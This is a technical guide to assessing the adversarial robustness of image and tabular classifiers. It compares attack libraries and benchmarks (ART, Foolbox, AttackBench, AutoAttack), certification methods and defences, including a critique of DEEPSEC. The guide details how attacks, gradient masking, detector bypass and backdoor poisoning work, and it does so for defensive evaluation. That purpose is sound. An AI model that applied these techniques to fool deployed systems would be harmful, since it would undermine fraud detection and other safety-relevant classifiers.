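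### A fraud model on tabular data

Image attacks assume that every input value is a number that can change slightly in either direction. Table columns seldom work this way. A fraud model, for example, might use the payment amount, account age and merchant category. Models usually store a category as one column per option, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.3 can change a grocer's category from (1, 0, 0) to (0.7, 0.3, 0), which no real payment could have.

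Rounding to the nearest real category gives (1, 0, 0) again. When ε is below 0.5, the original category always keeps the largest value, so an ℓ∞ attack followed by rounding can never change the category.

Columns also depend on each other. If a table stores the number of items, the unit price and the total, a simple consistency check would reject a record in which only one of them had been changed. Some changes also take more effort than others. A fraudster can choose a smaller amount in a second but has to wait a year to make an account a year older. Columns are usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the size of a change, which ε limits, doesn't reflect the effort it takes.

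*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measured how attacks designed for images perform on tables. It tested five white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD, the closely related basic iterative method, DeepFool, and the Carlini and Wagner attack) against logistic regression, a small neural network and two transformers, with random Gaussian noise as a baseline. Of the 11 datasets, three mixed numbers with categories and eight had only numbers.

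The three ℓ∞ attacks fooled the models most reliably, and on the numerical datasets the single-step FGSM often did about as well as the iterative attacks. But the altered rows didn't look much like real ones. On COMPAS, a mixed dataset, every row from the ℓ∞ attacks was a statistical outlier, compared with 6% to 9% of rows from Carlini and Wagner and 22% to 51% from DeepFool.

On the Adult dataset, 99 of the 105 columns encode categories. Against the neural networks, every attack except PGD left these columns almost untouched and changed most of the numerical ones. PGD changed about half of the category columns. He et al. attribute this to its projection step, but a simpler explanation fits the result well. PGD starts by adding random noise to every column. Because category values of 0 and 1 sit at the edges of the legal range, the noise pushes them outside it half the time, and clipping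 restores them. The noise alone would therefore change about half of the category columns, even if the attack did nothing specific to categories.

In the study by He and colleagues, DeepFool gave the best balance between fooling the model and staying unnoticed. The separate measurements support this better than the combined score does. That score is the harmonic mean of four measures, for which lower is better, and it stays close to the smallest of them. Measures of 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give about 0.04, so one good result can hide three bad ones. The distance measure also uses the ℓ2 norm, which DeepFool was designed to minimise.

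Their attack success rate also counts rows the model had already misclassified. Logistic regression classified only 63.7% of the Higgs dataset correctly, so an attack that did nothing would have had a success rate of about 36%.

The study also found a problem with default settings. Against one of the transformers, the basic iterative method did worse as its perturbation budget grew, with its success rate falling from 100% to about 40% on one dataset. Reducing the relative step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and increasing the number of steps from 10 to 20 removed the drop. Foolbox's documented defaults for this attack are also a relative step size of 0.2 and 10 steps, so a Foolbox user testing a tabular model could see the same drop and wrongly conclude that the model is robust to large changes.

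None of the four measures in TabAttackBench checks whether an altered row could exist. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that check. Its open-source tool, AURORA, runs attacks in two versions. The unconstrained version is the attack as originally published. The constrained version repairs each row afterwards by rounding whole-number fields and keeping only the largest value within each category.

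The test used a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features. The model was 99.3% accurate on the 1,000 samples used for the attacks. The table gives the share of predictions that changed under untargeted attack.

| Attack | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) | 0% | 0% |
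| A2PM, designed for tables | not applicable | 89.2% |

Unconstrained HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that may contain only 0 or 1. Its score fell from 81.8% to 0.12% after AURORA penalized such unrealistic rows. A2PM, which changes categories to other valid categories and capped numerical changes at 20%, did more damage than any image attack. It finished in 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes.

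The image attacks could lead an assessor to overestimate or underestimate the model's vulnerability. The 81.8% overstates what HopSkipJump can do with legal records. But an assessor who threw out the illegal records and ran no other attacks would have concluded that the model was nearly invulnerable, even though A2PM could change nine in ten of its predictions. The same underestimate appears in AURORA's own robustness score, which runs from 0 to 100. In the worst-case setting, the model scored 73 against the unconstrained attacks and 13 against the constrained ones together with A2PM.

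The percentages come from one model with four features, so they won't carry over to a fraud model. The reason for the gap should still apply, because it is present in any table with categorical fields. The repairs make each field valid on its own but don't enforce dependencies between fields, which Silva and colleagues leave to future work.

For the fraud model, the assessor needs attacks that change only what a fraudster can change, and only by permitted amounts. If the model consists of decision trees, the attacks must also work without gradients. ART can wrap CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM models and includes HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, but the assessor has to add the repair step. ART also has LowProFool, an attack for tabular data that concentrates its changes in the columns least likely to attract attention. It needs gradients, so it suits a neural network but not a tree model.

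AURORA includes A2PM and has the repair step built in. URET requires more preparation because the user must first list the allowed changes, such as lowering the amount by 5% or switching to another merchant category. The tool then searches for a sequence of these changes that alters the model's answer. This is probably the most realistic approach for fraud, since the user can leave out anything a fraudster can't do.

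Attacks that account for cost remain the hardest to find in a general toolbox. He et al. describe research attacks that keep within a financial budget, others that respect the constraints of a dataset, and one adaptation of boundary attacks to real fraud-detection systems. Neither ART nor Foolbox lists the constrained version of PGD that He et al. mention, so an assessor who wants these attacks will have to use the researchers' own code.

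### Disturbances without an attacker

Many input problems arise without an attacker. Cameras produce noise and blur, and customers change their habits after training ends. In these cases the assessor wants to know how often the model fails under ordinary conditions, which an attack that searches for the worst case doesn't measure.

Foolbox covers simple image corruptions well. It calls all 43 of its entries attacks, but 17 of them add noise, blur the image, reduce its contrast or invert its colours. The plain noise entries draw one sample of noise of a fixed size, which approximates ordinary use. The repeated ones draw 100 samples by default and look for any that fools the model, so they can give much higher error rates. If a single sample fools the model 1% of the time, at least one of 100 independent samples will fool it about 63% of the time. Reporting the second figure as the model's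 error rate under noise would greatly overstate it.

The blur and salt-and-pepper entries work differently again. They increase the disturbance until the model fails, so they measure how much it can tolerate.

A noise requirement may also need converting into the toolbox's units. A requirement for a camera system would probably state the noise as a standard deviation per pixel, whereas Foolbox's Gaussian noise has a fixed ℓ2 size for the whole image. The ℓ2 size is roughly the standard deviation times the square root of the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to an ℓ2 size of about 2.8. Clipping the noisy pixels to the valid range makes the noise smaller than intended, and Foolbox has separate attacks that correct for this.

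The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also has functions for Gaussian noise, shot noise, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and rotation, but they are part of a technique called expectation over transformation. An attacker who alters a road sign can't control the lighting or camera angle, so the technique averages the attack over many random conditions to find a change that works in most of them. An assessor could probably reuse the functions on ordinary images with some code.

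Neither library provides a standard set of disturbances with agreed severities, so two teams that report accuracy under blur may have tested different kinds or amounts of it. ImageNet-C, by contrast, is a public test set that applies fixed kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression to photographs at five severity levels. RobustBench, a leaderboard of defended image models, scores corruption robustness as well as resistance to attacks. These benchmarks help most when the assessor's model handles the same kind of photographs. For X-rays or factory cameras, the assessor has to choose disturbances and severities that match what the equipment produces.

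A toolbox can't generate shifted data in the same way, because nobody knows in advance how the world will change. Drift monitors such as Alibi Detect and Evidently AI can raise an alert after deployment, but the alert doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. Measuring accuracy requires correct labels for the new data, which can take weeks to arrive in fraud detection. Before deployment, the assessor can train a copy of the model without the most recent months of data and test it on those months, without using a robustness toolbox.

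## Checking that the attacks find the worst case

A toolbox can offer the right attack and still carry it out badly, which makes the model's robust accuracy look higher than it should.

*AttackBench*, first posted in 2024 by researchers in Genoa, Cagliari and Montréal, tests the implementations themselves. It covers 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from the attacks' inventors and from six libraries: ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib. AdvLib is a smaller PyTorch library by Jérôme Rony, who also co-authored the benchmark.

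The team attacked five models trained on CIFAR-10 and four trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. One model in each group has no defence. The CIFAR-10 group also includes a model with a certified defence and one that masks its gradients, which the team chose to test how the attacks would perform. The team ran all 102 implementations on the CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on the ImageNet models. The paper reports 815 tested configurations, but its breakdown adds up to 650.

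Every attack had a limit of 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass, which computes the model's answer, or a backward pass, which computes a gradient. Counting steps would have been unfair because one attack may need two passes per step and another many more. The benchmark stops each attack at the limit and keeps the smallest successful change it found. Many libraries return the last change instead, which can be larger. The attacks ran with their default settings, except that the team shortened most versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack to fit the limit.

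Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD don't minimize the size of the change, so the benchmark runs them repeatedly with different values of ε to search for the smallest one that works. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has one ε that fails and one that works, it keeps testing the midpoint between them. Each image gets ten runs, which leaves about 200 queries per run.

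### How the score works

The security evaluation curve plots robust accuracy against the budget ε. It is computed from the smallest distance at which an attack fools the model on each image. An image the model already misclassifies counts as a distance of zero, so the curve starts at the clean accuracy ρ (the accuracy without an attack) and falls as the budget grows. A better attack makes the curve fall sooner.

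The area A under the curve, from zero to a limit ε₀, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the average distance over all the images, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. A small area means the attack needed only small changes.

Areas from different models aren't comparable, because a tough model produces a large area under any attack. The benchmark therefore needs a reference for each model. For every image it takes the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found. These distances give a second curve, with area A\*, and ε₀ is the budget at which this curve reaches zero. The score, called optimality, is

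optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*)

An attack that fooled nothing would leave the curve flat at ρ, and the area under it would be ρε₀. The numerator is how much the attack reduced that area, and the denominator is how much the best results reduced it.

Suppose ρ = 0.9, ε₀ = 1, A = 0.6 and A\* = 0.3. The attack reduced the area from 0.9 to 0.6, while the best results reduced it to 0.3. Optimality is the ratio of these reductions, (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5. An attack that matched the best distance on every image would score 1. The rankings use the average score over all models for a dataset, written as a percentage.

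The score depends heavily on ε₀, which a single image can determine. Suppose that for one image in a thousand in this example, the model can be fooled only at a distance of 3. ε₀ then triples, while both areas grow by just 0.002. Optimality rises to 2.098 / 2.398, or about 0.87, although the attack is no better than before. An optimality of 90% therefore doesn't mean that the attack's changes are 10% larger than necessary.

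### The best attacks

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

APGD, or Auto-PGD, is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and shortens them when the loss stops improving. The targeted version aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. PDPGD, DDN and σ-zero are minimum-norm attacks. Nearly all the high-scoring attacks use only the direction of the gradient, and the top-ranked ones also change their step size during the run.

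Some of the benchmark's authors also helped invent σ-zero and DDN, and AdvLib, which ranks well, is Rony's library. That is a reason for some caution, but APGD comes from outside the team and does about as well. The team has also published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

No attack averaged 100%, so each missed some smaller changes that another attack found. The ranking also doesn't account for running time. On ImageNet under ℓ1, APGD scored 98.0% and PDPGD 97.3%, but APGD took about three times as long. An assessor with many models to test could reasonably choose PDPGD there.

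### One attack, several versions

The most striking result is the gap between versions of APGD. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarised the benchmark and gave these figures as the drop from AdvLib to ART, without mentioning that they apply only to ℓ1. In the per-model results, however, AdvLib's own version averages about 81%. The gap is much smaller in ℓ∞, the norm that most assessors will use, where the original scored 97.5% and ART's version 77.5%.

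The table below gives averages over the five CIFAR-10 models. Where *AttackBench* doesn't state an average, it is calculated from the paper's per-model results. FMN is the fast minimum-norm attack, BIM is the basic iterative method, and a dash means the results don't include that version.

| Attack and norm | Original code | AdvLib | Foolbox | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, ℓ1 | 90.9% | 80.8% | – | 25.6% |
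| APGD, ℓ2 | 92.9% | 90.8% | – | 71.5% |
| APGD, ℓ∞ | 97.5% | 96.2% | – | 77.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | – | 54.7% | 79.7% | 82.4% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | – | 93.2% | 91.2% | 88.2% |
| FMN, ℓ2 | 89.3% | 90.8% | 53.9% | – |
| FMN, ℓ∞ | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% | – |
| BIM, ℓ2 | – | – | 88.3% | 22.6% |

AdvLib, Foolbox and the inventors' own code supply most of the top-ranked implementations, while ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust seldom appear among them. But ART has the best ℓ2 version of PGD in the table, well ahead of AdvLib's, and Foolbox's FMN matches the original in ℓ∞ but falls far behind it in ℓ2. An assessor therefore has to check the particular attack in the particular norm rather than rely on a library's general reputation.

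The paper attributes ART's low APGD score to random restarts. ART's version starts from five random points by default, while the original and AdvLib versions start from one. Under the benchmark's rules, these restarts use up queries needed to search for a smaller ε. If every restart runs to its full length, a single run uses about 1,000 queries instead of 200, and the search reaches the query limit after two of its ten runs. The ℓ1 search begins at ε = 10, so it might stop after succeeding at 10 and then at 5, even if a change of size 1 would have been enough.

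Someone who runs ART's APGD at one fixed ε with no query limit wouldn't have this problem, because the restarts would give the attack more chances to succeed. Part of the gap therefore comes from how the benchmark uses the attack, and an ordinary ART user should expect a smaller gap.

Restarts probably don't explain the whole ℓ1 result, though. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 model, ART's version scored 95.8% in ℓ2, close to the original's 97.9%, but in ℓ1 it scored 12%, compared with 96% for the original. Both norms used the same number of restarts, so something specific to ℓ1 must have contributed. One possible cause is the step. As the paper explains elsewhere, a plain ℓ1 step works badly on images because it changes only one component at a time. The original code has a special ℓ1 variant of APGD that changes many components at once. If ART's version lacks this variant, a better search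 over ε wouldn't fix its ℓ1 score.

The paper gives the loss function as a second cause, unrelated to ART. On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% in ℓ2 and 97% in ℓ∞, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. (The paper's table of top attacks nevertheless lists the two ℓ2 versions as similar.) The original used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, while AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio by default. This loss is the gap between the model's score for the right class and its highest score for a wrong one, divided by the gap between its first- and third-ranked scores.

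The division matters when a model is very confident, because cross-entropy then becomes almost flat and its gradients are so small that rounding can wipe them out. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the model look more confident but doesn't change the ratio. This is probably why AdvLib's choice helped. The inventors' own code therefore isn't always the safest version to use.

Smaller differences affect how much computation an attack needs. ART's version of the Carlini and Wagner attack computes separate gradients for two class scores to get the gradient of their difference, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 model in ℓ2, ART's version made about 475 forward passes within the query limit and scored 84.8%, while CleverHans's made 1,000 and scored 95.5%. ART's version might well catch up with more queries.

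### Faults in the code

The team also lists five programming errors:

- The original code for the Brendel and Bethge attack crashes if any of its starting points fails to fool the model.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks crashes on a batch that contains a label equal to the number of classes.
- The FAB attack in Torchattacks crashes in ℓ1, because the code has no case for that norm.
- ART's JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels, has no untargeted version.
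- Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes while bringing a change back inside the budget.

The ART entry is a missing feature, and users will at least notice the other four problems. The Foolbox crash matters most to an assessor who chose that library for its ℓ0 attacks. Foolbox's other main ℓ0 option is the Brendel and Bethge attack, whose versions for the other three norms were among the worst performers on CIFAR-10. None of the six ℓ0 implementations with published scores comes from Foolbox or ART. For ℓ0, the original σ-zero code is the better choice.

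Failures that are harder to notice are more dangerous. In the main ℓ∞ tests, APGD from Torchattacks made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it can't have attacked anything. Its success rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 model was 5.2%, which is the share of images the model already misclassified. When the team ran the images one at a time instead of in batches, the same code had a success rate of 98.5%, among the highest. A user who missed the problem would have reported a robust accuracy of about 95% for a model with no defence.

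This case also exposes a fault in the benchmark. The formula should give a score of zero to an attack that never succeeds, but the results give it 66%. The scores of implementations that failed on most images are therefore unreliable. This problem mostly doesn't affect the table above, because the versions in it nearly always succeeded once the budget was large enough.

These findings all describe code from 2024 or earlier, and Cinà and colleagues repeat them without retesting. Foolbox had no commits in 2025, so any fault it had at the end of 2024 was still there a year later. ART's code did change in 2025, but its number of restarts is a setting, `nb_random_init`, which a user can set to 1 regardless. For the other findings, an assessor has to test the installed version.

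A few quick checks would catch most of these faults. The first is to run the attack on a model for which the smallest successful change is known. For the two-feature classifier from the first section, the smallest change that brings the score to zero is about 0.27 in ℓ∞ and 0.4 in ℓ1. An attack that reports success with a smaller change has a measurement error, and one that needs 0.6 in ℓ1 is weak.

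The second check is to allow changes of any size. Any working attack should then fool the model on almost every image, since it could replace the whole picture. Foolbox's Brendel and Bethge attack would have failed this check, because its average success rate in ℓ1 was 38% even with no limit on the size of the change. On the undefended model it made 634 forward passes and no backward ones, so it seems to have used them to look for a starting point.

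The assessor can also run the same 20 images in one batch and then one at a time, and count the passes. If the results differ, the problem is in the code. Finally, the assessor can give the attack ten times as many steps. A large drop in robust accuracy means the first run stopped too early, and the second may have too.

### Limits of the benchmark

*AttackBench* covers only untargeted, gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, so it does not rank Square Attack, HopSkipJump or any attack on text or tables. An assessor with a fraud model can use the same method but can't rely on the published rankings.

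The reference curve shows only the best results that the tested attacks found. All of them could have missed a smaller change to the same image, in which case the true A\* would be lower. A new attack can also lower the scores of existing attacks, so scores should be reported with a date. If a new attack reduced A\* in the worked example from 0.3 to 0.2 without changing ε₀, the old attack's optimality would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43.

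An attack with a high average score may still fail badly on the assessor's own model, particularly if that model has an unusual defence. AdvLib's ℓ2 version of FAB, an attack that repeatedly jumps to its best estimate of where the model's answer changes, scored 96.9% against the undefended CIFAR-10 model but only 1.2% against the model that masks its gradients. It still fooled the second model on 98% of the images, but only with changes far larger than necessary. The original APGD scored 92.8% on that model.

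The models and test images are public, so the inventor of a new attack could tune it to them. The team suggests a hidden test set as a safeguard. Results from the default settings are useful because they show what a careless user would get, but an expert with the same library might do much better.

### AutoAttack

Because no single attack works best in every case, many researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are forms of APGD, one using cross-entropy and the other the difference of logits ratio. The third is a targeted version of FAB, and the fourth is Square Attack, which randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that lower the model's score for the correct class. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under each of the four attacks.

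The four attacks in AutoAttack cover different weaknesses. When a confident model flattens one loss, an attack on the other loss may still work. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack at a fixed budget, which makes it a natural standard for comparable results. However, because AutoAttack's design is fixed, a defence can resist all four attacks and still be vulnerable to a different one.

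*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether an assessor needs AutoAttack, which takes much more computation than a simple attack. The study rated 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including robustness to attack. It measured robustness by running FGSM and PGD, taking the geometric mean of the two resulting accuracies and dividing it by the clean accuracy. Repeating the analysis with AutoAttack led to mostly the same conclusions about which kinds of training and architecture help.

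With AutoAttack, average robustness over all the models fell from 0.20 to 0.04. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64, where 1 means identical order. The ranking of models by all nine qualities also changed substantially, and with AutoAttack, its top five models all had adversarial training.

The comparisons between training methods show the difference more clearly.

| Compared with ordinary training | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
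|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| A1, a 600-epoch training recipe | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Self-supervised pre-training, then full fine-tuning | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Semi-supervised training | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |

The A1 recipe looks almost as good as adversarial training under FGSM and PGD, but it has almost no robustness under AutoAttack. The paper can still say its conclusion holds, because both tests show an improvement, but an assessor who had picked an A1 model for its robustness would have made a serious mistake. Two smaller benefits that looked statistically significant under the weaker attacks disappear under AutoAttack.

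The adversarially trained models scored higher against AutoAttack (0.68) than against FGSM and PGD (0.52). At the same budget, a stronger set of attacks can't leave more images correctly classified. The two tests therefore probably differed in budget or some other setting, which may also explain part of the change in the other rows.

Hesse and colleagues kept FGSM and PGD for their main results because AutoAttack reduced almost every undefended model to below 0.1, which left little to compare. They also cite criticism that AutoAttack alters images so much that the changes are easy to detect, and that its results depend on image resolution. Their choice is defensible for a study that ranks ordinary models on many qualities, but an assessor who has to find the worst case needs to know about that drop, which FGSM and PGD would not have revealed. Those two attacks can serve as a quick first screen,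 since a model that fails them needs no further testing.

### Bounds from below

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates, which are proofs, give a lower bound. If a tool certifies the correct answers on 480 of 1,000 test images, true robust accuracy on those 1,000 is at least 48%. If the best attacks leave 620 images correct, it is at most 62%. The 140 images that the attacks leave correct but the tool doesn't certify are undecided. Both figures must use the same norm and ε to bound the same quantity.

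The simplest proofs track ranges of values through the model. In the two-feature classifier, with weights (2, −1) and input (0.5, 0.2), an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 lets the first feature fall to 0.25 and the second rise to 0.45. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.05, which is above zero, so we know without running an attack that the label can't change.

In a deep network, the ranges soon become too wide. Suppose two internal values both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the output is 1 plus the first value minus the second. The output is always 1. A tool that tracks the two ranges separately doesn't account for the values being equal, so it gives the output a range of −1 to 3. As a result, it can't certify a model that is actually safe. More precise methods keep track of such links or split the problem into cases, but they take longer and can fail on large networks.

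Randomised smoothing avoids this problem. It adds random noise to an input many times, takes the model's most common answer, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how far an attacker would have to move the input to change that answer. The method scales to large networks, but its guarantee carries a small, stated chance of error. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so it is lost if the original model is deployed instead.

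ART offers more for this check than the other general toolboxes. It includes randomised smoothing, range-based methods for neural networks, and a verification method for models made of decision trees. Its CLEVER score only estimates the smallest input change that would fool the model, though it is easily mistaken for a certificate. For exact proofs about neural networks, an assessor would normally use a dedicated verifier such as α,β-CROWN, Marabou or NeuralSAT.

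A provable defence can also make a model much less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a sound certificate may still be of little use. The certified CIFAR-10 model in *AttackBench* misclassified about 61% of the images before any attack, compared with about 5% for the undefended model.

Certificates also depend on the software that issues them. Verifiers are complicated programs, and a bug can make one declare an input safe when it isn't. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer on difficult problems. SoundnessBench, a set of test problems for verifiers, avoids this difficulty by using networks that were trained to make a mistake at a chosen point within the budget. They were also trained so that ordinary attacks wouldn't find that point. A verifier that certifies one of these inputs must be wrong. The tests exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

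A simpler check is to attack every image that the verifier has certified, using the same norm and budget. A single success proves that the verifier, the attack code or the setup contains an error. If all the attacks fail, the verifier may still be faulty, since attacks would also miss the hidden mistakes in SoundnessBench. A second verifier that shares no code with the first gives better protection. Any input that one verifier certifies and for which the other reports a counterexample deserves a closer look.

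## Comparing defence support and testing a defended model

Some toolboxes also supply defences. Adding a defence changes the model, so the assessor has to test it again. Attacks that worked before may now fail even if the model is no safer.

### What the toolboxes supply

| Toolbox | Adversarial training | Input preprocessing | Attack detection | Filtering of poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
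| ART | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DEEPSEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AdverTorch | Example code | Yes | No | No |
| CleverHans | Yes | No | No | No |
| Foolbox | No | No | No | No |

**Adversarial training** trains the model on adversarial examples. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, training looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

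The inner maximum is an attack, usually PGD, which looks for the most damaging change δ to each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. If the attack takes ten steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

Of the four kinds of defence, adversarial training has the best evidence. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks against 16 image models. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the basic iterative method (BIM) cut an undefended model's accuracy from 92.6% to zero. A model trained with PGD started lower, at 87.3%, but kept 48.3% under the same attack. AutoAttack results from Hesse and colleagues (2025) also favour adversarial training.

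**Input preprocessing** alters each input before it reaches the model, for example by compressing an image as a JPEG or rounding its colours, to try to remove the attacker's small changes. In the same tests, JPEG compression lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 92.6% to 80.9%, and accuracy under the strongest attack was still 0.0% at this budget. Dong and colleagues judge these filters more favourably because the filters helped slightly against some attacks and are simple enough to combine with other defences.

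**Detection** leaves the model unchanged and adds a test that rejects suspicious inputs. Attacks are rare in most systems, so false alarms matter a great deal. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs, it raises about 50 false alarms for each attack.

A detector also has to withstand an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker searches for an input that both fools the model and gets a low suspicion score. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods this way in a 2017 paper. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several papers that each broke many defences.

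**Filtering of poisoned data** happens before or during training. ART's original method, activation clustering, trains a model on the suspect data and records the values in its last hidden layer for each training example. It uses these values to split the examples under each label into two clusters. With the backdoor that makes a classifier read a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, the examples labelled "speed limit" should split into a cluster of real speed limit signs and a smaller cluster of stickered stop signs, because the model recognises the two by different features. The user inspects the smaller cluster, removes the bad examples and retrains the model.

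The method depends on poisoned examples being distinguishable from clean ones, and an attacker who knows this can look for poison that blends in. A small cluster may also contain clean but unusual examples, such as speed limit signs at night. Neither DEEPSEC nor the benchmark by Dong and colleagues tests poisoning, so they provide no evidence on whether these filters work.

### The DEEPSEC case

A long list of defences can include some that no longer work or never worked. DEEPSEC is the best-known comparison that obscured this problem.

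In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) built a platform with 16 attacks and 13 defences, and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained ordinary models, ran the attacks on them and saved the resulting adversarial examples. They then built the defended models and tested them on the saved examples. They concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. On CIFAR-10, naive adversarial training, a weak early form of the method, had the highest average security, ahead of PGD training.

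Carlini (2019) rejected most of this in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, which he also presented as a poster at the conference where the DEEPSEC paper appeared.

His first objection is that none of the attacks ran against a defended model, so the experiment measured only whether saved examples made for one model transfer to another. The DEEPSEC paper called this white-box testing, but an attacker with white-box access would attack the defended model directly.

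He also objected to averaging accuracy across attacks. Suppose a model keeps 90% accuracy under one attack, 80% under another and 10% under a third. The average is 60%, but an attacker can use the third attack and reduce accuracy to 10%. Accuracy falls further if the other attacks fool the model on some of the remaining images.

DEEPSEC also averaged results across attacks that use different norms, so its averages don't reflect how anyone would attack a system. According to Carlini, a score of 60% means that an attacker who picks an ℓ∞ attack half the time, an ℓ2 attack 45% of the time and an ℓ0 attack 5% of the time, then chooses at random among the attacks of that type, would fail 60% of the time.

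Dong and colleagues' results show how much these two choices matter. The table covers six of their CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For "transferred BIM", they ran BIM on a different model and reused the examples, and for "direct BIM", they ran it on the model itself. The last two columns are calculated from their results for 11 attacks.

| Defence | No attack | Transferred BIM | Direct BIM | Average of 11 attacks | Lowest of 11 |
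|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 70.2% | 48.3% | 60.8% | 48.3% |
| Certified training | 66.3% | 56.7% | 34.3% | 43.8% | 32.9% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 58.9% | 3.2% | 26.4% | 0.0% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 60.0% | 23.5% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| Diverse ensemble | 94.1% | 71.4% | 12.2% | 38.8% | 2.4% |

With transferred examples, the undefended model looks as robust as the one with PGD training. Dong and colleagues made these examples on an adversarially trained model rather than an undefended one, so this isn't an exact rerun of DEEPSEC. Ranking by the average also wrongly places the random self-ensemble, which adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions, above certified training, although an attacker who chooses the best attack does more damage to the self-ensemble. Another model averages 28.1% although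 several attacks reduce it to zero.

### Faults in DEEPSEC's code and statistics

Carlini checked four attacks and one defence in DEEPSEC's code and found at least one serious fault in each. The clearest case is FGSM on MNIST, where DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4% but his own version reached 66% on the same model. The success rate of JSMA, which changes a few pixels, rose from 76% to 95% when he used the CleverHans version. He also compared DEEPSEC's 82.4% for PGD with the 100% in earlier work, but this is weaker evidence because the earlier figure comes from a different model.

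The faulty defence was PGD training. DEEPSEC mixed clean images into the training data, used a network that was too small, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of the 83 the method calls for. This may be why the weaker form of adversarial training came out ahead. An assessor who gets a defence from a toolbox could also get a faulty version, because it would still be called "PGD training". Dong and colleagues avoided this risk by using the original researchers' code and trained models.

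The critique contains several other objections that apply to any comparison:

- DEEPSEC reported no error bars. Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so a ten-point gap between two single runs could easily be chance.
- Two success rates had different denominators. A single-step attack scored 39% against PGD training and its iterative version only 16.3%, but the 39% came from just 134 images and the 16.3% from 1,000. That is about 52 successes against 163.
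- Some budgets were far too large. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, and no model can be expected to classify that correctly.
- DEEPSEC tested defences outside their stated threat models without pointing this out. PGD training for ℓ∞, for example, makes no promises about ℓ0.

Dong and colleagues object that DEEPSEC tested defences with adversarial examples made from undefended models, contained some incorrect implementations, and reported averages as scores. They credit all three objections to Carlini, so theirs is not an independent review. Their own experiments support his case better than their repetition of his objections does.

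In a May 2019 critique, Carlini advised against using DEEPSEC to evaluate defences until someone had confirmed that the remaining code was correct. The code last changed on May 21 of that year, according to the *DEEPSEC* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

### How gradient masking happens

Running the attacks directly on the defended model avoids DEEPSEC's main mistake, but the defence may still hide the gradients that the attacks need.

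The two-feature classifier from the first section shows how. Its weights are (2, −1), and the input (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.8. A defence that rounds each feature to one decimal place before it reaches the model removes any tiny change, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. FGSM then leaves the input unchanged, and measured robust accuracy on this input is 100% at any budget.

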